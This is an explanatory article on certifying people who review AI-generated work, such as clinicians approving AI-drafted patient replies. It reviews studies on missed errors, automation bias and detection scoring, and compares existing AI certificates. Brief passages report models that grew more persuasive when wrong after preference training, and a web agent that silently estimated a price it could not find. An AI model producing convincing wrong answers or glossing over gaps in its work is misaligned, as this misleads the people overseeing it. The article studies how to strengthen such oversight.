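# Certifying people to check AI-generated work

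## What is being certified, and why an ordinary qualification may not show it

In many professions, an AI system now writes the first draft of a document and a person decides whether it goes out. A *reviewer* is a person who checks AI-generated work and accepts, corrects or rejects it. The reviewer's approval protects people only if the reviewer can tell sound work from work that reads well but is wrong. Certifying reviewers means testing this ability against a stated standard and vouching for those who meet it. Research on how well people review AI output is recent and fairly thin, so test designers have to borrow from professions that have been testing people on finding faults for longer.

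A hospital may need to decide which of its clinicians can approve AI-drafted replies to patients. Patients write to their care teams through a portal, a secure site linked to their medical record. They sent an average of 0.99 messages each in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, according to HealthDay's *Patient portals now routine part of health care* (2026). An AI tool reads each incoming message and drafts an answer. Most healthcare organisations require a clinician to review the draft before sending it, according to the trade publisher TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*. Drafts almost always needed a clinician's edits in the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

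It is less obvious who that clinician should be. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes how messages typically reach medical assistants or care coordinators first, who then route them to a physician. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) looked at how useful the drafts were to various members of the care team, so physicians are not the only candidates. The hospital could let every physician approve replies, let experienced nurses do so too, or limit the role to people who have passed a test in reviewing.

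Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what she can take for a sore knee. The AI-drafted reply suggests ibuprofen with food for a few days and tells her to call if the knee swells. This advice would suit many patients, but it is dangerous for her because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. Nothing in the draft's wording shows the problem, so the reviewer has to learn from her medical record that she takes warfarin.

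### Two neighbouring tasks that are easy to confuse with this one

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight of AI into layers. In the layer they call real-time oversight, a person stops, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm; their example is a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient. The hospital's reviewer works in that layer. In other layers, people monitor the tool over many cases so they can retrain or redesign it, and compliance officers enforce the regulations and contracts that apply to it.

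Auditing an AI system or its developer belongs with this longer-range work. An auditor examines testing records, the company's procedures, and error rates across thousands of replies. Someone could do this well and still miss the problem in the ibuprofen reply, while a nurse who would catch it at once may not know how to tell whether a model's performance has declined since last year. A qualification in auditing AI systems is therefore little evidence that its holder should be approving replies.

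Detecting whether AI wrote a text is also a separate matter. Teachers and editors may need to do that, but the hospital already knows its own software produced the draft. Knowing whether AI or a physician wrote a reply doesn't establish whether it is correct, and being good at recognizing AI prose doesn't help a person notice the warfarin.

### Why good work of one's own is weak evidence

A physician answering the knee question from scratch would begin with the patient, and probably with her medication list. A reviewer begins with a finished answer whose focus is already set, and has to work out what should be there before noticing that it is missing. *For the record*, a review of voice tools that draft clinical notes, says that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the clinician must recognise an absence. AI replies to patients seem prone to such omissions. Dartmouth researchers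 found that models without special adaptation rarely asked patients follow-up questions and tended to over-diagnose and over-treat, according to TechTarget's *AI patient portal message may increase clinicians' cognitive burden*.

Fluent writing also makes AI errors harder to notice. A supervisor can often spot a trainee's poor reply by its clumsy phrasing or muddled explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the explanations that accompany AI answers help readers judge if the answers are right. The study followed two openly available models through successive stages of training, including preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the kind of response people prefer. One test used wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that had already fooled raters who saw the answer alone. Raters who also saw one model's explanation judged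 71.7% of such answers correctly before preference optimisation and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that smoother prose had removed the cues that gave errors away. They also found that the explanations from more accurate models tended to be less help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Three AI models, standing in for human readers, made most of the judgements in that work, so it is indirect evidence about people. In the human part, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. The gap and the sample are both small, so the result is stronger evidence that the explanations helped little than that they did harm.

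Reviewers still need professional knowledge. A reviewer who does not know that ibuprofen and warfarin interact will not flag a draft that overlooks the interaction, however carefully she reads. Ordinary clinicians can also catch many errors. *For the record* cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But knowledge does not guarantee that a reviewer will notice an error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports a simulation in which primary care physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the flawed AI drafts.

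The usual medical exams mostly require candidates to produce something. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) lists written papers, essays, problem-solving exercises, and practical exams in which candidates move through timed stations, taking a history at one and examining a patient at another. Multiple-choice questions are closer to reviewing, because candidates have to reject plausible wrong options, but candidates usually know that one option is best and can compare the options. The reviewer at the hospital sees a single draft, has nothing to compare it with, and does not know whether it contains a flaw.

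Kaplan (2026), a provider of professional assessments, supports this argument with an example from law. Judges in more than 40 countries have dealt with lawyers who cited nonexistent cases in their filings, and a public database holds more than 1,900 such rulings. Kaplan argues that nearly all these lawyers were competent by the standard of their qualification, but that nobody had tested whether they could recognise errors in fluent AI-generated text. The company has a commercial interest in new kinds of exam, and its article does not analyse existing ones. Some of the rulings may also reflect a lack of diligence, since an invented case is easy to expose by looking it up and some lawyers may not have checked. A test of error detection might not reveal this problem, because the people taking it would know they were being tested.

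### Credentials and a record of practice

A *credential* is a formal statement by a third party that a person has met a stated standard. A *licence* is a credential that the law requires before someone may do the work, and a *certificate* is one that people obtain voluntarily. The hospital's physicians hold licences to practise medicine. A certificate in reviewing AI-drafted messages would be additional, and the hospital could choose whether to ask for it.

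Lawmakers have sometimes treated the professional licence as enough. In California, an AI-generated message about a patient's health must normally carry a disclaimer, but AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the statute, exempts messages that a "licensed or certified" provider has read and reviewed. "Certified" there refers to a health professional's status under state law, not to a certificate in reviewing, and the exemption sets no standard for how well the provider must review.

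The hospital might also skip tests and rely on *practice-based competence*, which is ability inferred from a person's experience, supervised performance or record of outcomes at work. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, sorts the evidence about doctors into patients' outcomes, the process of care, and volume, meaning how often the doctor has done something. For a reviewer of replies, volume would be the number of drafts approved, and process might be whether she opened the medication list each time. Norcini warns that volume doesn't show that anyone did the work properly, and that outcomes are hard to attribute to one person when a team provides the care. Reviewing has a further problem because an approved draft looks the same in the log whether it was flawed or sound, so a nurse who approves everything can build up a long record with almost no errors in it.

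Whichever kind of evidence the hospital prefers, it needs to check that evidence for reliability and validity. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from luck or an easy set of drafts. *Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, in this case that the person will catch flaws at work. A reliable test can have poor validity, for instance if it consistently picks out the people who know the most pharmacology.

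### Counting what a reviewer catches

Scoring a reviewer requires knowing which drafts are flawed. An *adjudicated case* is one whose status as sound or flawed is settled independently of the person taking the test. Test designers can also create flawed cases by planting a known flaw, called a *seeded error*, in a draft they have otherwise verified.

The reviewer scores a *hit* when she flags a flawed draft, a *miss* when she lets a flawed draft through, and a *false alarm* when she flags a sound one. Her *hit rate* is the share of flawed drafts that she flags, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound drafts that she flags. The *base rate* is the share of all drafts that are flawed, and it can make a simple percentage score misleading.

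Suppose the tool writes 200 drafts and 20 of them are flawed, a base rate of one in ten. One reviewer approves all 200 without reading them and is right 180 times, or 90%. A second reviewer catches 15 of the 20 flawed drafts but wrongly flags 18 of the 180 sound ones, so she is right 177 times, or 88.5%. The first reviewer has the higher overall accuracy even though he caught none of the flawed drafts. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues give equal weight to right and wrong answers in their measure.

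The base rate also changes how likely a flag is to be right. If only 4 of the 200 drafts were flawed and the second reviewer kept the same rates, she would catch 3 of them and wrongly flag about 20 sound ones. Most of her flags would be mistaken, and her colleagues might start to complain, even though her skill has not changed.

Reviewers also differ in how suspicious they must be before they flag a case. This threshold is their *criterion*. A nurse who decides to be more careful and flags anything slightly odd will score more hits and more false alarms, without getting any better at telling flawed drafts from sound ones. That ability is her *sensitivity*, which psychologists measure with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime").

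*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output and to miss problems it fails to flag. A physician who would never have suggested ibuprofen herself may accept it because it is in the draft. If the software also highlights drug interactions but misses this one, she may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the reply is safe. Test designers have to decide whether to let reviewers use such aids. An *unaided test*, taken without the AI checking tools the reviewer normally uses, shows what she can do alone, but she could do better or worse with the tools.

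### Miller's four levels

Medical educators sort this kind of evidence using a pyramid of four levels, which Miller (1990) proposed in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*. Miller held that no single method of assessment could cover medical practice, as *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016) recounts. Educators have begun to use the levels for AI skills too, for example in *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education*. The middle column of the table shows the methods that Witheridge and colleagues list, and the last column applies the levels to the hospital.

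| Level | Usual methods in medicine | A reviewer of AI-drafted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Written and multiple-choice exams | States that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin and that AI drafts can leave things out |
| Knows how | Essays and problem-solving exercises | Explains how to check a draft against the patient's record |
| Shows how | Simulations, clinical exams, people trained to play patients | Goes through a set of drafts, some with seeded errors, under test conditions |
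| Does | Direct observation in real clinical settings | Catches flawed drafts during an ordinary shift |

A detection test measures what a person can do when tested ("shows how"), but the hospital wants to know what they do in routine work ("does"). Norcini counts observation as evidence of "does" only if it is routine or covert, because otherwise the person is being tested again. He also calls it a "sensible but still unproved assumption" that assessing real practice reflects routine performance much better than testing does. He was writing in 2003 about doctors in general, but his caution is a fair reason not to assume that a supervisor's impression must be better than an exam because it comes from the ward.

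Witheridge and colleagues have a different worry, that examiners can see what a candidate does in a practical exam but have to guess at the reasoning. They cite a study of 65 fourth-year medical students in which scores on such an exam did not correlate with diagnostic reasoning or diagnostic accuracy, though they concede that the early studies were small and confined to single centres. A test of checking drafts could have the same problem. A nurse might reject the ibuprofen reply because she finds its tone too breezy, and a crude scoring scheme would count that as a hit.

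Good evidence of what someone "does" may still not be enough to decide whether to let her work alone. *Entrustment Decision Making* proposes a fifth level, "trusted", above Miller's four, on the grounds that removing supervision also means accepting some risk and judging that the person has enough experience to cope with the unexpected. For the hospital, the unexpected includes drafts with kinds of errors that were not in any of the test cases.

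## How often professionals miss flaws in AI-generated work

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the hospital's situation. Twenty practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they reviewed, edited and "sent". Four of the 18 drafts contained a serious error. According to PcMED Project, each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected them all. On average, the physicians caught about one in three of the errors.

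The errors were of quite different kinds. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a typing error in a drug's name, out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the ketoacidosis error, which required a diagnosis. At least 13 missed the typing error, though it was visible on the screen.

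Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the flawed reply unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% of all the physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that judged its reviewers by how often they edit would have counted those physicians as careful.

Neither summary gives a false-alarm rate, and this design makes one hard to measure because a physician who rewords a sound draft may think it is wrong or may just dislike the tone. The experiment therefore shows how many flaws got through, but not how well the physicians could separate flawed drafts from sound ones. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have misjudged the child's symptoms when writing the reply themselves. The experiment also used only four errors, and a different four might have produced a rather different average.

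### Silent defects in computer code

Programming is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can establish whether code works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people doing six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the check did not catch. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

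Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They were aged 19 to 35 and most rated their Python as intermediate, so the figure applies more to people who can program than to professional developers. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the advanced group had only seven people. Experience with AI agents showed no relation to success. These results are slight evidence that knowing the subject helps a reviewer more than knowing the tool.

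The results also depended heavily on the defect. One task asked for code to add up gym members' charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Nine of 12 participants fixed this. Another task asked for code to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, and the agent's version also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten. One of 12 fixed this. Dissanayake and colleagues had not seen such a gap when they piloted the tasks. If they had planted only the refund error, they might have concluded that people oversee coding agents quite well.

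Most of the misses came from people who had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant made some check beyond the compulsory one. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code. The supplied example would not necessarily reveal the refund error. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the total was zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and failed to see what it meant. In four more they recognised the defect but could not repair it.

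After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants checked about as often as before, but more of their checks were relevant to what the task required. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train reviewers, but participants may simply have become quicker to suspect a defect rather than better at judging code. One said that failing a task he or she had felt sure of suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The study included 72 tasks with correct code, but Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants made unnecessary repairs to it. That figure would help to separate the two explanations.

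Participants also seemed to pay closer attention for a short time after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

### Checking an agent's account of its work

False alarms can be calculated for one of the recent experiments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that browses the web to answer questions and leaves a trace, a step-by-step record of its actions with screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

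In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right figure.

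The second study tested three ways of summarising a trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong when a flowchart showed the agent's steps, and 65% when a checklist showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap. Participants' comments also help to explain it. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. A flowchart encourages that judgement, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly.

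For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist to help people find errors, and compared it with the ordinary trace. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. They also rejected two of 24 correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display, which accounts for the whole difference in accuracy. The new display therefore did not help participants catch more errors, even though they knew their job was to decide whether each answer was right. They did correctly reject wrong answers somewhat faster with it.

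### Confidence against detection

The experiments give a hospital little reason to expect that reviewers will know when they are out of their depth and ask a colleague. In the programming study, participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and for 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was only slightly higher on the defects they fixed than on those they did not, and it stayed high after they had seen their first-round results. Nearly everyone got the timetable task wrong, but the average confidence rating for it was 4.1.

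In the third study of agent traces, the new display raised confidence most among people who were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new display. With the new display, they were more confident than people who had caught an error, who averaged 4.2. Each average is based on only 11 to 13 judgements, so the exact values mean little, but they do not show that a display that makes people more confident also makes them more accurate.

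Biro and colleagues measured what physicians thought of the tool. Medical Economics reports that 90% trusted its performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. These answers concern the drafts as a group, and 14 of the 18 were free of planted errors, so a physician could reasonably trust the tool as usually right. But that trust does not help her find the four drafts that need correcting.

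People's reports of their own effort were more informative. Sixteen participants in the programming study fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves on average almost one point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. They also usually spent longer on that task. Across the study, successful attempts took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. It may therefore be worth asking a reviewer whether she checked a particular draft more carefully than usual, but probably not whether she is careful in general.

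Some of the misplaced confidence may come from how developers train the models. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on human feedback became more convincing to people when they were wrong. During training, people can approve a wrong answer because it is persuasive. The study tested earlier models, so its result shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. A more recent experiment by Zhu and colleagues, on explanations of AI answers, had a similar result but relied mostly on AI models as stand-ins for readers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then found that changing only the presentation of wrong answers could raise confidence in them. Neither study repeated Wen's comparison with professionals checking work in their own field, so how much more persuasive today's models are to a physician or a lawyer is unknown.

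### Studies in which review worked better

Other evidence is more favourable to human review. The most striking is in *For the record*, where review removed most of the clinically significant errors made by speech recognition. This may be largely because of the kind of errors involved. *For the record* also describes a transcription system that turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice this error, because the advice makes no sense. Speech recognition produces many errors of this sort, whereas nothing in the text alerts the reader when a language model leaves something out.

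*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial with eye doctors in Kyoto. One group edited AI drafts of discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, and the other wrote the same documents from scratch. Seventeen doctors finished. Specialists who did not know how each document was produced scored it out of ten. For discharge summaries, edited drafts scored 7.8, unedited drafts 6.0, and documents written from scratch 6.9. For referral letters, the scores were 8.0, 5.3 and 6.8 respectively. In the main analysis, the advantage of edited drafts over doctors' own writing was statistically significant only for referral letters.

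The doctors improved the drafts by a fair margin, but the study doesn't show how many errors they caught. Takayama and colleagues planted no errors, and they didn't count the errors doctors found or the correct statements doctors wrongly flagged. A higher overall mark doesn't prove that a doctor caught an error, because cutting a rambling sentence can raise the mark as well as removing a false one. Only one specialist marked each case, so nobody could check whether another would have agreed.

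The Kyoto doctors also had an easier task. Their AI tool filled a template with facts from the patient's record, and the doctors had that record in front of them, so they could check a sentence against its source. Biro's physicians needed knowledge that was in neither the draft nor the patient's message, such as the current vaccination guidance or the diagnosis that a child's symptoms suggested. This doesn't explain why so many of them missed a typing error in a drug name, and inattention seems a more likely cause of that. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance may have dropped because most drafts were fine, and they also mention overwork.

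Clinicians in live use do not seem to accept every draft either. In the pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, nearly every draft needed editing, and few clinicians used the drafts at all. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. Not all the unused drafts were rejected, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including the many that never received an answer. Clinicians can also edit a draft without correcting its error, as Biro's physicians did. These logs are evidence that clinicians find many drafts unsuitable, but they do not show what happens when a draft looks suitable and is wrong.

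### Whether an AI checker could do the job instead

If people miss this much, the hospital might do better to buy a second AI system to check the first, and the case for doing so has become stronger. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human readers on 200 reports from a hospital in Wenzhou. Half of the reports contained a total of 120 errors, and the other half had none. There were two human readers at each of four levels of training. The table gives the average for each level, with separate figures for omissions (something missing from the report) and additions (something that should not be there).

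| Checker | Errors found | False-alarm rate | Omissions found | Additions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% | 78% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% | 72% | 63% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% | 72% | 84% |
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% | 75% | 66% |
| Doctors in other fields | 66% | 13% | 59% | 58% |
| Readers who were not doctors | 38% | 17% | 20% | 32% |

On this task, an AI checker was about as good as a specialist and clearly better than a doctor from another field. The differences in total errors found between the two models and the radiologists are too small to mean much, given 120 errors and so few readers. Both models are older, and current ones may do better.

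Radiologists found roughly twice as many errors as readers without medical training and raised far fewer false alarms, so they were better at telling sound text from flawed rather than just readier to flag it. Senior radiologists, however, did no better overall than junior ones. The radiologists' 80% is also far higher than the one in three that Biro's physicians managed. The Wenzhou readers only had to find errors, and those errors were visible in the text, whereas Biro's physicians were answering patients. Both differences would tend to raise the radiologists' score, and we can't tell from these two studies which mattered more.

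The way the Wenzhou study compiled its list of true errors favors the winning model, DeepSeek-R1. A junior radiologist marked errors first, AI models including DeepSeek-R1 searched for any that remained, and a senior radiologist decided which to keep. Errors that DeepSeek-R1 could find were therefore more likely to be listed than errors it could not. The senior radiologist's review limits this bias but could not add errors that nobody had noticed.

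A more general objection to AI checkers is that they may have the same blind spots as the system that wrote the draft. How much this matters depends on how far the misses overlap. Suppose a tool misses 17% of errors and a radiologist misses 22%. If their misses are unrelated, about 4% of errors will get past both. If the radiologist misses everything the tool misses, 17% will. This assumes that the radiologist reads as carefully with the tool as without it, which automation bias gives some reason to doubt. The Wenzhou results suggest that people and models differ in what they overlook, which is a good argument for using both. DeepSeek-R1 found 93% of errors of meaning, against 74% for senior radiologists, but it did much worse than junior radiologists on additions.

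Those errors, though, were made by radiologists. An AI checker may have learned the same outdated guidance, or received the same incomplete record, as the AI that wrote the draft. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built put a green tick beside each requirement listed as met in the agent's trace, so any mistake in the trace produced a mistaken tick. Some participants in the programming study likewise asked the agent that had written the code to check it. The risk of shared errors is a strong objection to a checker that uses the same model or information as the writer. It is a plausible objection to an independently built checker, but none of these experiments tested it. It also applies to human checkers, since a physician who has not seen the new vaccination guidance will approve the AI's outdated advice.

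Another reply is that the tool cannot cover some cases. Zhou and colleagues started with 4,480 corrected reports and kept 1,363. They left out, among others, reports whose errors could be confirmed only by looking at the scan again, reports with a revised diagnosis and controversial reports. The study therefore covers mistakes that a reader can find in the wording of a report, such as a contradiction or the wrong side of the body, but not a fluent report that describes the wrong disease. This clearly limits what the study can prove, but it is a weaker argument for human review in the long run, because developers can give a checker more to look at. A tool with access to the medication list could catch the warfarin problem in the ibuprofen reply, while a nurse who never opens the list could not. The argument therefore favours human reviewers only where they look at information that the tool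 lacks.

The remaining argument is that somebody has to answer for the decision. A patient harmed by a bad reply can complain about a physician, and the physician can explain herself and change how she works. This is a good reason to keep a named person in charge, even if machines get better at detecting errors, but it does not show that the person will catch any. Dissanayake and colleagues make this point about their own participants, who remained formally responsible for code that many of them had not understood well enough to judge. A hospital that keeps a physician in the process for this reason still needs to know whether she finds errors that the automated checker misses.

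## What current certificates and laws require of reviewers

Most AI certificates on sale in 2026 show what a person knows about AI or about managing AI systems. Of the five credentials and tests in the table below, only a short test for employers has candidates look for flaws in AI-generated text.

ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers a certificate in AI auditing, Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers one in AI governance (AIGP) and describes its format in its *Certification FAQs*. AT*SQA's *AI For Testers Certification* is a set of short exams for software testers. Generative AI Foundations, listed in the *Certification* entry on the American careers site My Next Move, is a basic certificate for people with no particular background. Selection Lab's *AI Editing & Verification* is a test employers can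 give job applicants.

| Credential or test | What the candidate does | Format | Pass mark | Renewal | Reliability or validity figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA (ISACA) | Answers questions on governing, running and auditing AI systems | 90 multiple-choice questions, 150 minutes | 450 on a scale of 200 to 800 | Every three years, by continuing education | None in the candidate guide |
| AIGP (IAPP) | Answers questions on AI governance | 100 questions, 165 minutes | 300 on a scale of 100 to 500 | Every two years, by continuing education | None found |
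| AI for Testers (AT*SQA) | Takes exams on AI concepts and on testing AI systems | Four separate exams, length not given | Not given | Options exist, details not given | None found |
| Generative AI Foundations | Answers questions on the basics of generative AI | 40 to 50 questions, 50 minutes | Not given | Every five years, by re-examination | None found |
| AI Editing & Verification (Selection Lab) | Answers questions about flaws in AI text | 20 multiple-choice questions, about 15 minutes | Not given | Not given | None found |

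The last column matters most to a hospital choosing between certificates. The hospital needs a reliability figure to tell whether a nurse who narrowly failed would pass if she sat the test again next week, and evidence of validity to tell whether people who pass catch more errors than people who fail. The organisations may hold such figures privately, as large certifying bodies often do, but the hospital can't rely on figures it hasn't seen.

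### Certificates in auditing and governing AI

The AAIA is for people who already hold an audit qualification. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 33% of the exam is on governance and risk, 46% on AI operations, and 21% on auditing tools and techniques. The topic closest to reviewing, the supervision of AI systems, including their outputs, is one of seven under operations. If the seven carry equal weight, it accounts for about six of the 90 questions. A candidate could answer all six by choosing the best policy for supervising a tool that drafts replies, without reading any of the replies.

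The exam conditions also suit a test of knowledge better than a test of reviewing. Candidates may not bring notes, reference materials or a calculator, but reviewers often find errors by looking things up, as the nurse who catches the ibuprofen reply does by opening the patient's medication list. Wrong answers also carry no penalty. If a detection test had no penalty for false alarms, a candidate could get full marks by flagging every draft.

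The AIGP is similar in this respect. One sample question in the IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) has answer options such as data drift (a change over time in the data a system receives), data quality and latency. Someone monitoring an AI system would need to understand these, but they would not help a reviewer decide whether a particular reply is safe to send.

Both pass marks are scaled scores. Some versions of an exam are harder than others, so ISACA converts the number of right answers to a common scale before reporting it. A score of 450 out of 800 therefore doesn't mean that the candidate answered 56% of the questions correctly, and ISACA's guide doesn't give the number of right answers needed to pass. The IAPP's *AIGP candidate handbook* gives a little more detail. An exam development board uses statistical analysis to help decide how many of the 85 scored questions a candidate must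 get right, and that number becomes 300 on the scale. The other 15 questions don't count. This is a respectable way to decide how much a candidate must know about AI governance, but the pass mark doesn't show how many flawed drafts she would catch.

People can also pass after several failures. ISACA allows four attempts in 12 months, with waiting periods of 30 to 90 days between them. A candidate who had a 30% chance of passing each time and learned nothing in between would have a 76% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. Candidates presumably do study between attempts, so some later passes reflect real improvement, but an employer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the holder improved or got lucky.

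People who pass are unlikely to take the exam again. ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* requires holders to complete ten hours of AI-related education a year, and ISACA does not let them retake the exam while they are certified. AIGP holders submit 20 education credits every two years and pay a fee, according to the IAPP's *AIGP exam*. A hospital that wanted an up-to-date score for someone certified three years ago could not get one from either exam.

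ISACA's candidate guide also mentions accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for bodies that certify people. The guide lists four older ISACA certificates under this accreditation, but not the AAIA. Even for those four, accreditation mostly concerns how the certifying body runs its programme. ISACA describes it in terms of openness, balance, consensus and due process, none of which measures how well certified people do their jobs.

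The certificates can still be useful to the hospital. Someone trained in audit sampling could help it decide how many approved replies to recheck each month, and someone trained in governance could write the policy on who approves what.

### Software testers and the claim of 99%

Software testers look for faults for a living, but the AI exams from AT*SQA are mainly about testing AI itself, so they may not be what the hospital needs. They cover basic concepts, what to test in an AI-based system and how to test it. AT*SQA lists a fourth exam, on using AI to test, as "coming soon". A program written by AI isn't necessarily an AI-based system. For example, the gym-billing code that ignored refunds in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues was ordinary Python, and finding the fault would take ordinary testing skill.

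*Trusting AI to Test AI?* is an advertisement for testers certified by ASTQB, an American body that offers certificates in general software testing. The advertisement cites unnamed "studies" in which people without specialised certificates typically find fewer than 35% of defects, and claims that certified testers have shown the potential to find more than 99%.

The lower figure is believable because it is close to the share of silent defects fixed in the programming experiment, though most of those participants were not professionals. The comparison with certified testers is much weaker because it sets what uncertified people typically do against what certified people could do. It is also unclear whether the 99% describes one tester or a process with several rounds of checking. Even if certified testers do find far more defects, they may have been more experienced before they were certified.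 To show that the certificate identifies better testers, researchers would have to give the same flawed programs to certified and uncertified people of similar experience. ASTQB, which sells the certificates, names no such study, so a hospital should give the 99% no weight.

### A fifteen-minute test of finding flaws

Selection Lab's test is much closer to the hospital's problem. It covers factual inaccuracies, fabricated sources, faulty logic and unsuitable tone. It is also meant to show whether a candidate can tell when a text needs a full review rather than a quick check.

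Twenty questions in 15 minutes leave 45 seconds for each. That is enough time to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the previous sentence, but hardly enough to look up a source or check a draft against a patient's record for omissions. In the programming experiment, people who fixed a silent defect took almost 11 minutes on average. The comparison is rough because writing code is slower than reading text, but a test this short probably has to rely on flaws that people can spot from the text alone.

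Combining different kinds of mistakes in one score can also hide a weakness. Suppose a test has five questions on each of the four kinds of mistake. A candidate who misses three of the five fabricated sources but gets everything else right will score 17 out of 20, or 85%. That looks like a good score, but a law firm would be making a serious error if it let her check court filings. A separate result for each kind of mistake would help, though five questions are too few to judge a candidate reliably.

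Selection Lab recommends the same test for lawyers, journalists, consultants, HR staff and others, so its questions can't depend much on knowledge of the law or any other specialist subject. Yet subject knowledge made a clear difference in the radiology study from Wenzhou, even among doctors. A general test may identify careful readers, but a hospital would still need to check whether they know enough medicine.

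Selection Lab's page also doesn't state whether any of the texts are free of mistakes. If every text contains a mistake, the test can't produce a false-alarm rate, and candidates will soon realise they should always report a mistake. Selection Lab publishes no pass mark either, so the result isn't really a credential, because candidates have no stated standard to meet. It is better understood as one piece of information for an employer choosing between applicants.

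### Professional examinations and the translators' standard

Professional exams could fill the gap in subject knowledge, because they already test law, medicine or accounting in depth. Kaplan, which sells such exams, proposes that they also test four abilities: evaluating AI output critically, justifying a decision to depart from it, giving an AI tool good instructions, and knowing when to rely on the tool at all. The company acknowledges that designing these assessments is "mostly ahead of us", so there are no results yet by which to judge the proposal.

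Under Kaplan's plan, candidates would first show their basic knowledge without AI and then their judgement with it. In medicine, examiners might score how a candidate handles an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses, or whether she catches something a diagnostic algorithm missed. This would test reviewing and medical knowledge together, as a patient's message does. Asking candidates to defend their decisions would also help examiners identify the nurse who rejects the ibuprofen reply because of its breezy tone.

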